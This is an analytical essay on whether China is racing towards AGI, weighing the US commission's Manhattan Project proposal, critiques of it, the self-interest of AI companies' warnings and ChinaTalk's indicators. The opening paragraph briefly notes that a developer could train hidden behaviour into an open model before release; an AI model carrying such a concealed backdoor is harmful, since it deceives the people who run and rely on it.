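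Lehane also warned that the party could make DeepSeek manipulate its models to cause harm. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI #11* that this overlooked that the models were open. He was right that DeepSeek can't alter a copy someone has already downloaded. But a developer could train hidden behaviour into a model before publishing it, so openness doesn't remove the risk entirely.

Anthropic also warned the government about DeepSeek's R1, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek*. Its agreement with OpenAI adds little weight, because both companies compete with DeepSeek.

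### The call for a Manhattan Project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had gone further than OpenAI. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would give the programme's supplies a "DX rating", which puts orders ahead of other customers'. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

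One of them, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely looked for evidence of this in the 793-page report. He wrote in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that the report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in passages urging America to race. Helberg did not answer Lovely's request for comment. Helberg was also an adviser to the head of Palantir, which sells software to the American military and might have hoped for contracts under such a programme.

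Lovely also found basic mistakes. The commission referred to a product called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and described OpenAI as "a closed model". It defined AGI both as matching or exceeding human abilities and as surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task, so a programme based on its definition would have no clear end point. The mistakes suggest that no AI specialist checked the text, but they are weak evidence about the commission's knowledge of China.

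Lovely compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. It turned out to have four, while the United States had dozens. The comparison shows how an untested claim can drive policy, but it can't show that the claim about China was false. Lovely said he wasn't asserting that China was not racing.

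The commission might have had better evidence that it kept secret, since it received classified briefings and could put findings in a classified annex. But in an interview with Axios (2025) the following February, two commissioners, Michael Kuiken and Randall Schriver, defended the recommendation without hinting at any such evidence. Kuiken said he had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to warn them. He thought it critical for the United States to be "the first mover" on AGI, whereas Smith's use of the phrase did not refer to AGI.

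Kuiken's argument is precautionary and doesn't depend on China racing. A government can reasonably insure itself against something unlikely, but the same reasoning would justify racing any capable rival, so it isn't evidence of China's aims. The commission could have made a stronger case by quoting Liang Wenfeng, who had already said in 2024 that DeepSeek's destination was AGI. That would have supported a claim about only one Chinese company.

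Lovely's article also reprints a comment by the essayist Gwern that contains some testimony on the other side. The physicist Steve Hsu met investors, officials and researchers in China in 2024 and, by Gwern's account, found no interest in an AI arms race. People there expected to catch up a few years later if anything important happened. Hsu had long talked up China's technological strength, so this report is surprising coming from him. But the account is second-hand, and the visit came before R1 made Chinese investors and officials more confident.

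### An interested claim can be true

The belief that China is racing benefits American AI companies. *Against racing to AGI* identifies four assumptions behind the case for an American race: that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give whoever controls it a decisive advantage, that national security depends on who gets that advantage, and that another country is racing or probably will. Without the fourth, Washington has much less reason to hurry or to exempt companies from rules that would slow them down.

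Companies that warn senators a rival might gain an unbeatable lead also tell investors that they might gain one themselves. Anthropic wrote in a pitch deck, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

Such statements may still be true, but self-interest makes them less informative. Suppose OpenAI would warn of a Chinese race with a probability of 95% if there were one, and 80% if there weren't. Someone who thought a race 50% likely before hearing the warning should then raise that only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%. Suppose instead that a founder seeking money admits a weakness, and would do so with a probability of 30% if it were real and 5% if it weren't. Starting again from 50%, the same calculation gives about 86%. These percentages are invented,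 but they show why a reluctant admission can be stronger evidence than many eager warnings.

Independent evidence can make a speaker's motives irrelevant. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) told the White House that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity the previous year, while the United States had added only 51. OpenAI had a strong reason to choose this comparison because it wanted more electricity for its data centres. But anyone can look up energy statistics, and Chan, who does not run data centres, later gave Congress an even higher figure for 2025. China is building power stations much faster than the United States, but this does not show whether it wants AGI. OpenAI's interest is more apparent in its conclusions than in its figures.

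Self-interest also doesn't easily explain why these companies believe in AGI at all. OpenAI's founders made AGI their goal in 2015, when they had nothing to sell and no Chinese rival to warn about. Commercial interest can explain why the company now talks so much about China, but probably not why it was founded.

### Chinese witnesses

Chinese founders have to please investors, recruits and regulators, who want to hear different things. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot has called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years", which should appeal to an ambitious young researcher. Yan Junjie of MiniMax compared the road to AGI to the Long March, the Communist army's retreat in the 1930s, which is a safe comparison in front of officials. Alibaba's Eddie Wu reasoned that AGI would create the world's largest industry because wages make up half of global economic output, an argument suited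 to shareholders.

The date of such a remark also matters. In early 2024 the venture capitalist Allen Zhu dismissed people who believed in AGI as "delusional". At that time, a founder who talked about AGI risked putting investors off. By February 2025 Zhu said that DeepSeek was "almost making me believe in AGI", and talking about AGI could help a founder raise money. Liang's 2024 statement therefore deserves more weight than similar statements from founders who began making them after DeepSeek's success.

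Officials' statements are harder to judge. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition" in AI. ChinaTalk's Sceptic took this as a sign that China wasn't racing, while the Believer took it as diplomacy meant to avoid alarming Americans. A government would probably say this whether or not it was racing, so Ding's assurance is about as uninformative as OpenAI's warnings.

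Leaked remarks are meant for a different audience than speeches, but they are not necessarily more candid. At the leaked DeepSeek meeting, Liang had less need to please officials or reassure foreigners, but he was still raising money. His most trustworthy remarks are those that could have hurt his standing with the people listening, such as his admission that overtaking the Americans across the board was unrealistic. Leaks can also mislead because whoever passes them on may leave things out.

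American executives answer hostile questions in public, and knowingly lying to Congress is a crime. Chinese founders mostly don't face this check. It should make the Americans' statements of fact more reliable, but it does little to make their forecasts more reliable, because nobody can prove that a forecast was a lie.

### ChinaTalk's signs of change

ChinaTalk ended its early 2025 debate by describing what might show that China was turning towards AGI. The government or major investors would start "radically centralizing resources" and change their tone in public. ChinaTalk gave no date or probability, but these signs are specific enough to compare with the situation in late 2026.

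The first sign is at most half met, because resources have grown a great deal but are only slightly more centralised. China now has its first cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips, the State Council wants more very large clusters, and state-backed institutions have joined DeepSeek's second funding round. But the money is spread among rivals, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent each buy their own computing power. There is no evidence that Beijing has pooled the companies' chips or picked one laboratory to receive them.

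Chinese official language has also changed, though more than official priorities have. AGI entered the Five-Year Plan in March 2026, and in November the party's theoretical journal published a warning about an "intelligence explosion". Neither had a close parallel in early 2025. But in October the State Council still wanted the application of AI to drive innovation.

ChinaTalk's test for whether China has turned to AGI requires both changes together, and neither is complete, so China has not met it. ChinaTalk's conclusion that the Sceptic had the stronger case still holds for the government, although several of the Sceptic's facts, such as the low valuations of Chinese start-ups, are out of date.

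ChinaTalk's test didn't specify how much centralisation would count as radical, and it treated the government and private investors as interchangeable. A rich company betting everything on AGI is not evidence of a state programme. A better test for the government would be whether, by the end of 2027, it has given one laboratory exclusive use of at least 100,000 advanced chips for training.
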